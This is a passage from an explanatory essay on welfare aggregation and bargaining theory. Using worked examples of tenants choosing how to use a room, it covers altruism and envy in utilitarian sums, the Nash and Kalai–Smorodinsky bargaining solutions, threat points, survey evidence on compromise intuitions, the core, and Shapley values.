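Demski thinks this is unfair. He sees utilitarianism as something like a coalition of everyone, and doesn't want it to penalise its most caring members. In the extreme case, a perfectly selfish person does best, while the altruists scramble to help and get nothing back. This could also be a practical problem, because Primus could raise his weight from 8% below the others' to 10% above it by pretending to care about nobody.

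A reader who replied to Demski thought the lower weight was correct. If the aim is to satisfy people's preferences, Primus needs less help because he is pleased when the others do well. The reader thought that bad incentives should be dealt with separately, and that ignoring the people someone cares about fails to respect that person's preferences. The reader would reward people who become caring strategically, but saw no reason to reward those who simply care.

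The reader is partly right about Primus. Suppose the siblings have one theatre ticket, worth 1 unit of personal utility to whoever gets it. If Secundus gets it, Primus's total utility rises by 0.32, while Tertius's rises by only 0.18. But Primus's total utility rises by 1.13 if he gets the ticket himself, so he still much prefers to have it. A group that adds up total utilities nevertheless gives it to someone else. That is hard to defend if we regard the ticket as something to share fairly, but easier if we only want to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

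Demski suggests letting each sibling care only about the others' personal utilities. Tertius would then no longer favour Secundus over Primus. But the group's sum would still penalise Primus, who has a weight of 1.4 while the others have 1.5. To give all five the same weight, the group has to add up their personal utilities instead.

### Envy and Pareto improvements

Concern for others can also be negative. Suppose Lena envies Mara, and her total utility is

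U₁ = x₁ − 0.3x₂

where x₁ is her own personal utility and x₂ is Mara's. If Mara gains 1 and nothing else changes, Lena loses 0.3, so the change isn't a Pareto improvement. Turning the store into a garden room used to be one. Now it lowers Lena's total utility from 0.28 to 0.18, because Mara gains so much more than she does. Turning the empty room into a workshop is no longer a Pareto improvement either, and the criterion ranks 5 of the 15 pairs instead of 7.

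Envy of this sort may be common. Fels and Zeckhauser cite Erzo Luttmer's 2005 finding that people tend to value their neighbours' income negatively.

If Mara and Lena can pass personal utility between them without loss, Mara could get Lena's consent by giving her about 23% of the gain. For each unit of the gain, Lena would then receive 0.23 and lose 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23 through envy. Stronger envy makes agreement harder, and if each woman subtracts exactly the other's personal utility from her own, no change can help one without hurting the other. If each subtracts 1.5 times the other's, smashing both their bicycles could be a Pareto improvement, because each might lose 1 from her own bicycle and gain 1.5 from the other's loss. The Pareto criterion ignores the reasons for people's preferences.

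### When looking after oneself is efficient

Ray and Vohra prove that people with tangled feelings about one another can act independently and still reach efficient outcomes, which we might not expect given the results above. In their model, each person chooses an action, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, whether people love one another, hate one another or feel some mixture of the two. The main condition is that other people's actions affect you only through how well off those people are.

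We can check this for two people who dislike each other moderately:

U₁ = x₁ − 0.3U₂

U₂ = x₂ − 0.3U₁

Solving the equations gives U₁ = (x₁ − 0.3x₂)/0.91. The first person can affect only x₁, so she makes it as large as possible, and the second does the same with x₂. No other pair of actions is a Pareto improvement. The first equation can be rearranged as x₁ = U₁ + 0.3U₂, so a Pareto improvement would have to raise x₁, which is already as large as it can be. If they like each other instead, both total utilities rise with x₁ and x₂, so each still does best for both by making her own x as large as possible. For larger groups with mixed feelings, Ray and Vohra use a longer proof by induction on the number of people.

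They also require that any set of actions lead to exactly one set of total utilities, without runaway feedback, even when some people's utilities are held fixed. Each person's utility must also vary continuously with the others'. An example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom shows what can go wrong. Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy whiskey, up to one unit, but subtract twice the other's total utility from their own. If Hatfield drinks x₁ and McCoy drinks x₂, Hatfield's total utility is U₁ = (2x₂ − x₁)/3, and McCoy's is symmetric, so each man is better off drinking less. In equilibrium neither drinks and both get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank one unit.

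The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with an inefficient equilibrium. In one version, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2. We can write a cooperator's payoff as 9 minus twice the other player's payoff, and a defector's as 6 minus twice the other's. These formulas fit all four cases, but they describe hatred as strong as Hatfield and McCoy's. Ray and Vohra prove that fitting this game into their model always violates one of the conditions. They don't claim that games that meet all the conditions are common.

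Gifts show how restrictive the main condition is. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, points out that when two people care about a third, the third person's income is like a public good to them, because a gift from one also pleases the other. Suppose Mara and Tom each add 0.7 of Lena's utility to their own, and either can give up 1 unit to give Lena 0.9. Each would lose 0.37 by giving alone, so neither gives. If both gave, Lena would gain 1.8, and Mara and Tom would each gain 0.7 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.26. The theorem doesn't apply because a gift changes Lena's personal utility directly, not only through how well off the giver is. Similarly, it doesn't apply to Lewd and Prude because each cares about what the other reads, not about how satisfied he is.

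### Which preferences to count

The landlord could add up only personal utilities. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for something like this in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of something, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. If a calculation includes external preferences, he argued, a person's share depends partly on how much others like or respect them, so people no longer count equally. Leaving out external preferences removes the effects of both friendship and envy, so Lena's weight returns to 1 and Primus counts as much as his siblings.

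But the rule can reject something that everyone wants. When Mara and Tom both give to Lena, their personal utilities each fall by 1 and hers rises by 1.8, so the total falls by 0.2. A landlord who went by the total would rank the gifts as a change for the worse, although all three tenants prefer them. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* notes that people who care about one another may all prefer an option that a social planner ranks lower. The conflict isn't inevitable. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, gives conditions under which a criterion that combines people's preferences with their objective interests ranks options as the Pareto criterion does.

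It can also be hard to say which preferences are personal. If Lena wants the nursery only for the sake of the neighbour's children, excluding external preferences would remove her reason for wanting it. Most parents would find it odd to be asked how much they want something for themselves, apart from its effect on their children.

Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, which would leave out clearly antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice but keep goodwill towards others. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill between members of a moral community, so a person has no claim to have their hostile wishes counted but keeps all their other claims. With Lena's envy left out, the garden room is again a Pareto improvement on the store. The same exclusion would stop Otto from blocking everything out of spite.

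This doesn't help with double counting, because Mara's affection still gives Lena a weight of 1.5. It also isn't always clear which preferences are antisocial. Lena may dislike Mara's gain because Mara has had first choice of everything for years, which looks more like a complaint about fairness than like envy, but either could produce the same −0.3. And if seeing Mara's success makes Lena miserable, someone who cares about how people feel can't leave out her misery simply because they disapprove of its cause.

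The landlord could instead count everything. She would then never have to judge anyone's motives, and as long as she gave everyone a positive weight, she would never reject a change that all of them preferred. The main objection is that unpopular people could do very badly. Suppose Mara and Tom each dislike Lena enough to subtract 0.6 of her personal utility from their own. In an equally weighted sum of total utilities, Lena's personal utility gets a weight of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The group would then take something from her even if nobody else could use it. This seems a stronger reason against counting everything than the extra weight Lena gets from a friend.

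Personal utilities look like the best starting point for choosing the room, provided the landlord doesn't use them to forbid gifts. If Mara and Tom agree to give up something for Lena, the landlord has no reason to stop them merely because the total of personal utilities falls. But if only Mara cares about Lena, she can't give up the workshop on Tom's behalf. The workshop is worth 1 to him and the garden room only 0.6, so she would have to persuade him or offer him something in return.

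## Choosing by bargaining from a fallback outcome

If Mara needs Tom's consent, what he will accept depends on what he gets if they fail to agree. The disagreement point lists what each person gets in that case. For example, if nobody may use the room until all three tenants agree, the room stays empty when they don't, and the disagreement point is 0 for each of them.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should expect to gain from the chance to make a deal. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other without the other's consent. His answer also works for n people. Among the options and lotteries that leave nobody below the disagreement point, they should choose the one with the largest value of

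(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is person i's utility at the disagreement point. This number is the Nash product.

With an empty room as the fallback, the garden room has the largest product of gains of any definite use, 0.243. The workshop and the nursery both have a product of 0, because each gives somebody no gain. No lottery has a larger product than the garden room either, which you can check by dividing each person's utilities by what that person gets from the garden room.

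| Use of the room | Mara | Tom | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden room | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Workshop | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Library | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 2.61 |
| Nursery | 0 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| Store | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lottery's total is an average of these totals, so it can't exceed 3. Three numbers that are zero or more and add up to at most 3 have a product of at most 1, and the garden room's product is 1. The division multiplies every product by the same factor, so the garden room also has the largest product on the original scales, or on any others.

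### Why the conditions lead to the product

Nash didn't start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and showed that only the product meets them:

- Efficiency: the group never picks a bargain if another would be better for everyone.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible gains stays the same when people swap places, everyone gains equally.
- Scale independence: rewriting anyone's utility with a new zero or unit doesn't change which bargain the group picks.
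- Contraction: if some options become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the group still picks it.

Economists often call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. It concerns removing options from the list, rather than changes in how people value other options. Nash argued that if two people would settle on a certain bargain with every option available, they should be willing to agree in advance not to consider some of the others. Range normalisation moved the group from the workshop to the garden room when building rules forbade a nursery, but Nash's rule picks the garden room whether or not a nursery is on the list.

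To derive the result for the room, we use the rescaled numbers above and imagine that the three tenants could reach every combination of utilities that are zero or more and add up to at most 3. This set is symmetric, so everyone must gain equally, and by efficiency each must get exactly 1. The tenants' real options and lotteries all lie inside the set, and one of them, the garden room, gives everyone 1. By contraction, the tenants must still pick the garden room when only the real options and lotteries are available. By scale independence, they must also pick it on the original scales.

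The same steps work for other groups that can use lotteries. If we rescale so that the largest product occurs where everyone has 1, no option can have a total above n, the number of people. Otherwise, a lottery that gave such an option a small probability would raise the product above 1. Nash's own proof, for two people, encloses all the possible bargains in a square, including any that leave someone below the disagreement point.

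Instead of assuming that the rule wastes nothing, Nash could have assumed only that it always gives everyone some gain. Together with the scale and contraction conditions, this rules out waste. Suppose two people who care only about money can share up to €100, and the rule gives them €40 each. Reducing the total to €80 multiplies every possible gain by 0.8, so by scale independence each person should get €32. But €40 each is still possible, so by contraction they should still get €40. A wasteful rule therefore can't meet both conditions if it gives everyone some gain.

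### What the implied weights mean

The product rule doesn't require weights, but we can derive them from its result. A small change that adds δᵢ to each person i's utility raises the product if the sum of the δᵢ/gᵢ is positive, where gᵢ is person i's gain over the disagreement point. At the solution, the product rule therefore agrees with a weighted sum in which each person's weight is proportional to 1/gᵢ. For the garden room, the weights are 1/0.9, 1/0.6 and 1/0.45, or 1, 1.5 and 2 if we set Mara's at 1. These are the same weights we got when we used the garden room as the common unit.

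Nash illustrates these weights with a barter example. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and neither has money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. On the utility scales Nash uses, Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

Bill gives the ball to Jack, although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because its value is 1/5 (20%) of Jack's gain and 2/12 (about 17%) of Bill's. If the numbers were euros and the two men could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball. They would make every trade that raised their combined value, for a total gain of €18, and Nash's rule would give each of them €9.

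So Lena's weight of 2 means that 1% of her gain counts as much as 1% of Mara's, even though Mara's gain is twice as large on the table's scales. It doesn't mean that Lena enjoys things more or is worse off. The weights also change with the fallback. If the room stays a store when talks fail, the weights at the solution are about 1, 2.6 and 3.5, though the people and their preferences are the same. A person's capacity for well-being doesn't depend on what happens when talks fail, so the weights don't measure it.

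The rule can also give a more cautious person less. Suppose Mara and Lena divide €100 and get nothing if they disagree. Mara's utility is the amount she gets, while Lena's is the square root of hers, so Lena is more averse to risk. The product of their utilities is largest when Mara gets about €67 and Lena about €33. This split is plausible as a prediction, because someone who fears a breakdown will settle for less, but it is harder to defend as fair, since Lena may be cautious because she is poor.

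Because the weights depend on the result, the rule isn't a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi's theorem requires. When Mara and Lena both wanted one parking space, giving it to either for certain had a product of 1 × 0 = 0, while a coin toss had a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule therefore ranks the toss above both gifts, which violates expected utility theory. Peitler and Schlag use such a case to prove that no group ranking that obeys the theory can always select Nash's solution. They propose that an arbitrator apply range normalisation to the bargains that leave nobody below the disagreement point. In the room example, this again selects the workshop, which gives Lena nothing in return for her agreement.

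Their objection matters if the landlord wants to rank every option and lottery, but it matters less to tenants who only want one agreement that all of them will sign. Those tenants have good reason to prefer a rule under which everyone gains.

### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Nash's contraction condition ignores how well each person could have done. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed replacing it with a monotonicity axiom. In a simple form, the axiom is that if more bargains become possible, but the most that each person could hope for stays the same, nobody should end up worse off. Nash's solution violates it, as we can see if Mara and Lena choose what to plant in a shared flower bed.

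| Planting | Mara | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 1 | 0 |
| Flowers | 0 | 1 |
| A mixture | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Herbs (added later) | 1 | 0.7 |

If both women get 0 without an agreement, Nash's rule first selects the mixture, where the product of their gains is 0.5625. Once herbs become available, it selects herbs, where the product is 0.7. Lena's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7, although the women have more options and the most each could get is still 1. A defender of Nash would reply that Mara's gain rises by a third while Lena's falls by only a fifteenth.

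The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For the flower bed, the solution is a lottery with about a 77% chance of herbs and a 23% chance of flowers, worth 0.77 to each woman. For two people, it is the only solution that satisfies the monotonicity axiom, efficiency, symmetry and scale independence.

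In the room example, each tenant's best possible gain is 1, so equal fractions of that gain mean equal utilities in the table. Suppose the lottery gives the workshop probability w, the nursery n and the garden room g. Mara and Tom get the same expected utility when w + 0.9g = w + 0.2n + 0.6g, so n = 1.5g. Setting Lena's n + 0.45g equal to Mara's w + 0.9g then gives w = 1.05g. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they are about 30% for the workshop, 42% for the nursery and 28% for the garden room. Each tenant gets an expected utility of about 0.55. Compared with the garden room for certain, Lena gains 0.1, Tom loses 0.05 and Mara loses 0.35.

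The solution violates contraction, and with three or more people it can also violate efficiency. Peitler and Schlag define it for two people only. Suppose again that the rules forbid a nursery, so that Lena's best possible gain is 0.55. The largest equal fraction is now two thirds, from a lottery with a one-third chance of the workshop and a two-thirds chance of the library. This gives Mara and Tom 0.667 each and Lena 0.367. All three would prefer a lottery with an 18% chance of the workshop and an 82% chance of the garden room, which gives Mara 0.918, Tom 0.672 and Lena 0.369. But any lottery that includes the garden room gives Mara a larger fraction than Tom, so requiring equal fractions rules that room out, even though using it would help everyone.

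Kalai's proportional solution, from 1977, keeps people's gains in a fixed ratio and makes them as large as possible. With a ratio of 1:1:1, everyone gains the same amount, so nobody loses when more options become available, even if someone's best possible gain rises. But measuring equal gains requires a common unit. If the table's units are already comparable, the result is the same lottery as before. If one unit of Lena's is worth two of Mara's or Tom's, the lottery changes to 55% workshop, 27% nursery and 18% garden room, and Lena's utility on the table's scale falls from 0.55 to 0.35 because she needs fewer units to gain as much as the others. Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution wouldn't change, because neither compares units between people.

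### What the disagreement point decides

So far, everyone has had to agree before anyone could use the room. Other fallbacks lead Nash's rule to different results.

| If they fail to agree | Mara, Tom and Lena get | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| The room stays empty | 0, 0, 0 | Garden room |
| The room stays a store | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 89% garden room, 11% nursery |
| Mara and Tom build the workshop | 1, 1, 0 | Workshop |
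| A tenant drawn by lot decides | 0.67, 0.73, 0.33 | The same draw |

Using a store as the fallback helps Lena, even though it gives all three people the same utility of 0.4. The garden room would raise her utility above the fallback by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for Mara. Adding to a small gain raises the product of the gains proportionally more than adding the same amount to a large one, so the bargain includes some chance of a nursery.

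If Mara and Tom can build the workshop without her, Lena has nothing to offer them. The workshop is already their favourite, and any other bargain would leave at least one of them below the disagreement point. Kalai–Smorodinsky would also return the workshop. Neither rule protects Lena from other people's power once that power is part of the fallback. (With three people, we also have to ask which pairs can act without the third, which the product doesn't consider.)

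Letting a tenant drawn by lot choose the room seems a more even-handed fallback. Mara and Tom would each choose the workshop and Lena the nursery, so the draw gives a two-thirds chance of a workshop and a one-third chance of a nursery. No other lottery is better for one tenant without being worse for another, so the tenants have nothing to bargain over. The garden room, which won when the fallback was an empty room, now has no chance of being chosen.

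People may also change the fallback on purpose. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Each person first commits to what they will do if talks fail, and the bargain starts from there. Suppose Mara and Lena are dividing €100 and both care only about money. With no threats, each gets €50. Mara then threatens to block the bicycle shed if they don't agree, which would cost her €10 and Lena €40. The disagreement point is now −€10 for Mara and −€40 for Lena. The product of their gains from that point is largest when Mara gets €65 and Lena €35, so the threat gains Mara €15.

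Lena can answer with a threat of her own. If carrying it out would cost her €5 and Mara €30, the disagreement point becomes −40 and −45, and Mara's share falls to €52.50. In this example, each person's share depends on the difference between the two losses, so a threat can increase the share of the person making it even though carrying it out would hurt both people. The threat works only if the other person believes it, which is why the commitment matters.

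This may correctly predict how hard-headed people bargain, but it is poor advice for a landlord who wants to be fair, because it rewards Mara for being able to do damage. John Rawls objected to using bargaining theory this way in ethics, on the grounds that dividing things by people's threat advantage isn't what we mean by justice. One reply is to set the disagreement point by what people are entitled to. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that bargaining should start from a position in which nobody keeps what they gained by making others worse off. That would exclude Mara's threat to the shed.

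It wouldn't settle what to do about the workshop. If all three tenants pay equal rent and the lease gives each of them a say, Mara and Tom have no right to build it without Lena, and an empty room is a reasonable fallback. If Lena pays nothing towards the room, they may have that right. If the entitlements are unclear, the landlord could pick a fair default, such as equal shares of a sum of money or a random draw for the room. She then has to defend that default, which decides much of the result before anyone multiplies the gains.

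### What people call the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether the product or the sum comes closer to people's judgements. They asked online workers in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each would help three equally large groups by different amounts, for instance by cutting the cost of a medical visit or adding years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise".

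In the main set of scenarios, every group gained 1, 51 or 101 units from each proposal. The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios, and Moore and colleagues used 18 of those. Some participants saw a bar chart showing the sum as an area, some saw a three-dimensional chart showing the product as a volume, and others saw both charts or neither. For each version of the survey, they collected 216 answers to the scenarios in which the two rules disagree.

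| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The remaining answers went to an option that neither rule selects. People chose the option favoured by the sum less than a third of the time, which is less often than if they had guessed at random. The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they depict, since the product did best with the area chart. The charts did help people understand the task. Where both rules favoured the same option, 64% to 76% of answers matched it with charts, compared with 42% without them. Only about a fifth of applicants passed the chart-reading test required to take part, so the sample wasn't typical of the public.

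The results are weaker evidence for multiplying gains than they seem. With gains of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and product rules strictly disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The second proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153. The first has a much higher product, but anyone who likes equal shares or wants to help the worst-off group would also choose it. Moore and colleagues tested some of these alternatives. People favoured the product where it disagreed with maximin or with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. But for moderate penalties, the penalised sum and the product never disagreed in the main scenarios, so the experiment can't tell them apart there. In a second set of scenarios, with gains drawn at random from 1 to 101, the original sum and product rules disagreed in about 17% of cases, and people again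 leaned towards the product.

A utilitarian could accept all of these answers, because dollars and days aren't utilities. If the benefit to a group rises with the square root of the amount, the equal proposal has a total benefit of 3 × √51, or about 21.4, and the unequal one has 1 + 2 × √101, or about 21.1, so a utilitarian would choose the equal proposal too. The word "compromise" may also have led people to look for something that all the groups could accept, and they might have answered differently if asked for the best policy.

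Moore, Levine and Choi (2024) address the same question in *Perceptions of Compromise*, but nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment directly. Other findings are mixed. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people directly whether two bargaining outcomes were moral. In one scenario, over 80% judged Nash's outcome immoral, and in the other a plurality did.

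The setting may explain part of the difference. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions* reports studies in which 887 people judged the morally best way to split a fixed amount of money. When the two sides were negotiating, the judgements closely followed their bargaining power. When the money was a donation and the situation was otherwise nearly the same, people favoured equal shares or the disadvantaged side. In five related experiments with 3,025 people in the United States, participants thought it less appropriate for the party with less bargaining power to refuse an unpleasant task, or to ask the other to do it, than for the stronger party to do the same.

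So people may accept that Mara and Tom do better in a negotiation because they could build the workshop alone, without thinking the landlord should decide this way. She owns the room and is letting them use it, which makes her more like a donor than a party to their bargain.

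## When subgroups can act on their own

Nash's rule compares a full agreement with no agreement at all. With three people, a partial agreement may also be possible, in which two of them do something worthwhile without the third. Game theorists describe a cooperative game by listing what each coalition, meaning a subgroup that can act together, can secure on its own.

Suppose Mara, Tom and Lena repair bicycles on Saturdays. Nobody can earn anything alone, and the other combinations earn different amounts.

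| Who works together | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Any one person | €0 |
| Mara and Tom | €80 |
| Mara and Lena | €60 |
| Tom and Lena | €20 |
| All three | €100 |

The amount a coalition S can earn is called its worth, written v(S). The three earn the most by working together, but they still have to divide the €100.

### What transferable utility assumes

The table gives each coalition one number, although two or three people share it. This makes sense if the members can divide the money as they like and each person's utility rises by one unit with every euro. Moving a euro from Mara to Lena then lowers Mara's utility by one unit and raises Lena's by one. Economists call this transferable utility.

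As with other common units, this fixes a rate of exchange but doesn't imply that a euro does Mara and Lena equal good. Shubik's *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money* (1966) separates the two ideas with an example. One person's utility is x² + 2y and another's is x⁴ + 3y, where x and y are amounts of two goods. The second good works like money because each extra unit adds the same amount to a given person's utility. If there are two units of each good, the sum of the utilities is largest when the second person gets everything, but if we multiply the first person's utility by 100, the sum is largest when the first person does.

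Suppose we instead divide the first utility by 2 and the second by 3, so that a unit of money adds 1 to each. With this common unit, the total is largest whenever the second person has all of the other good, so maximizing it doesn't settle how the two should divide the money.

Utilities that can be compared are not necessarily transferable. Shubik imagines two heirs who agree that a painting is worth 100 to the first and 80 to the second. They may not sell it, neither can afford to buy the other out, and cutting it in half would ruin it. They could draw lots, with a 4/9 chance for the first heir, which would give each an expected value of 44.4. If they had enough money, the first heir could take the painting and pay the second 50, leaving each with 50.

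Transferable utility is least plausible for large sums. Shubik accepts Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century argument that an extra unit of money doesn't keep the same value over a wide range. The assumption is probably close enough for one Saturday's earnings.

### Divisions that no coalition can beat

The core is the set of divisions of the whole group's earnings that give every coalition at least its own worth. In the bicycle business, Mara and Tom must get at least €80 between them, so Lena can get at most €20. By the same reasoning, Tom can get at most €40 and Mara at most €80. Any division of the €100 within these limits is in the core, as long as nobody gets a negative amount. For example, the core includes the division that gives Mara €50, Tom €30 and Lena €20. It doesn't include an equal split, because Mara and Tom would get about €67 between them when they could earn €80 without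 Lena.

Now suppose every pair can earn €80. The three pairs' requirements add up to €240, which counts each person's share twice, so the three people would need €120 to satisfy every pair. They have only €100. The core is therefore empty: whatever division they agree on, some pair could do better by leaving.

For example, suppose they start with an equal split. Mara and Tom leave and take €40 each. Lena, who now has nothing, offers Tom €50 to work with her and keeps €30. Mara then offers Lena a split of €40 each, and Tom has to make the next offer. Both people in each deal gain from it, and the offers need not stop at any division.

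All three prefer the equal split to working alone, and it is Pareto-efficient, like any other division of the €100. But Mara and Tom can leave without Lena's consent, so unanimous agreement to a plan doesn't stop a subgroup from abandoning it. Majority voting over a fixed sum has the same weakness. If any two people can vote themselves the whole €100, no split can satisfy every pair, because that would take €150.

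For a larger group, we can test for an empty core by imagining that people split their time among coalitions. If each of the three spent half their hours with one partner and half with the other, and half the hours earned half the money, the pairs would earn 0.5 × 240 = €120. In a balanced game, the whole group can always match what its members could get by splitting their time in any such way. The core then contains at least one division of the money. Herbert Scarf proved that a version of this condition also guarantees a nonempty core when utility isn't transferable, and *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives another proof.

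### Sharing by average contribution

The core can contain many divisions or none. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that always selects exactly one division. A simpler rule, paying each person what the others would lose without them, would give Mara €80, Tom €40 and Lena €20, which is €40 more than they have.

Under Shapley's rule, we imagine that the three arrive one at a time and that each gets the amount their arrival adds. If they arrive in the order Mara, Tom, Lena, then Mara adds nothing, Tom adds €80 and Lena adds €20. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add over all possible orders.

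| Order of arrival | Mara | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, Tom, Lena | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Mara, Lena, Tom | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Tom, Mara, Lena | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Tom, Lena, Mara | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Lena, Mara, Tom | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Lena, Tom, Mara | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, calls the result a measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. According to Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, four conditions determine it. The shares add up to what the whole group earns, people in identical positions get the same share, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, is that if the group runs two businesses, each person's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from the two. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that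 the last two conditions can be replaced with the single condition that a person's share depends only on what they add to each coalition.

The Shapley value (50, 30, 20) is in the core, but only just, since Mara and Tom get exactly the €80 they could earn by leaving. The Shapley value can also lie outside the core. Suppose Mara can earn €90 with either of the others, Tom and Lena can earn nothing without her, and all three together still earn €100. Every division in the core gives Mara at least €80, because neither of the others can get more than €10. The Shapley value gives her about €63 and the others about €18 each. Mara and Tom would have about €82 between them, but could earn €90 by leaving Lena out.

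### When utility can't change hands

The three can't divide the shared room as they divide money. If Lena gets a nursery, she can't pass some of her enjoyment to Mara. A coalition's worth is then no longer a single number, and we have to list the combinations of utilities its members can reach. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, which appeared in its final form in 1969, extends his value to such cases:

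1. Choose a positive weight for each person.
2. For each coalition, find the largest weighted sum of utilities that its members can reach.
3. Calculate the Shapley value as if people could transfer weighted utility.
4. Divide each person's share by that person's weight. If the group can actually reach the resulting utilities without any transfer, they are a solution. Otherwise, try other weights.

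Suppose nobody may use the room until all three agree, but Mara and Tom can rent a workbench together elsewhere. The bench would be worth 0.5 to each of them, and Lena would get 0 because the room would stay empty. No other pair and no single person has an alternative.

With equal weights, the bench gives Mara and Tom a total of 1, and the highest total for all three is 2, from the workshop. Mara and Tom split the first unit between them and all three split the second, so the shares are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Only the workshop reaches a total of 2, and it gives Lena 0. To reach these shares, Mara and Tom would each have to give her 0.17, which they can't do, so equal weights fail.

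Now try weights of 1 for Mara, 1.25 for Tom and 4/3 for Lena. The bench is worth 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125, and both the workshop and the garden room have a weighted total of 2.25. The calculation runs as follows:

| | Mara | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bench's 1.125 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| Share of the extra 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Weighted share | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.375 |
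| Divided by the weight | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

A lottery with a 62.5% chance of the garden room and a 37.5% chance of the workshop gives the three exactly these utilities. Only these weights and their multiples work.

Without the bench, the method gives weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 and selects the garden room, the same result as Nash's rule. The bench lowers Lena's weight from 2 to 1.33 and her utility from 0.45 to 0.28. The weights come from the game and reflect what the three can do without one another. As under Nash's rule, they don't measure how much Lena enjoys a nursery. Shapley intended this. In a 1988 reprint of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, he treats comparisons between people as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that emerges from the solution.

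The garden room is in the core because it gives Mara 0.9 and Tom 0.6, so neither would leave it for the bench, which is worth 0.5. Shapley's method still moves away from the garden room, because it counts what Mara and Tom could do together even if they would never choose to do it.

Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, proved that, for a broad class of games, Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies a combination of Nash's conditions and those behind the original Shapley value. The conditions refer to people's utilities but not to the weights. One is Nash's contraction condition, under which removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice. Aumann defends it with a story about a committee that, after a long discussion, chose one of three candidates to invite as a speaker. He then remembered that one of the other two couldn't have come and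 suggested reopening the discussion. His colleagues laughed, although one of them had recently criticised the condition.

A game can have no solution of this kind, or several, each with its own weights. Aumann doesn't consider having several a defect. He compares the method to civil law, where more than one rule may apply to a case and a judge has to choose between them.

### Roth's counterexample

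The economist Alvin Roth (1980) objected in *Values for Games without Sidepayments* that Shapley's method can give highly counterintuitive results. In a version of his example, any two people can reach an agreement but can't change how it divides the benefits.

| Who agrees | Mara | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara and Tom | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Mara and Lena | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Tom and Lena | 0 | 10 | 90 |

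All three together can choose any lottery over these agreements. Mara and Tom can each get 50 by agreeing with each other, and neither can get more any other way. Roth concluded that rational people would end up with (50, 50, 0).

Shapley's method gives them 33.3 each because, with equal weights, every pair has a total of 100, which makes the three positions look identical. But Mara and Lena could share their 100 equally only if Lena could give Mara 40 of her 90, which the rules forbid. A suitable lottery gives everyone 33.3, so the result passes the final test, even though the calculation assumed impossible transfers within the pairs.

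Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, replied that Mara can't be sure Tom would refuse Lena. If Mara turns Lena down, Lena can make Tom the same offer, and if he accepts, Mara gets nothing. So Mara might accept Lena's offer out of caution, and Tom might do the same.

Aumann's reply is quite good when Lena's offer is close to 50 but weak when it is 10. If Mara turns down a certain 10 for a chance of 50, she gains on average as long as Tom is more than 20% likely to hold out. If Lena could offer 40 and keep 60, that chance would have to be above 80%. Shapley's method gives everyone 33.3 whether the offer is 10 or 40, which is a real weakness if we want to predict what the three will do.

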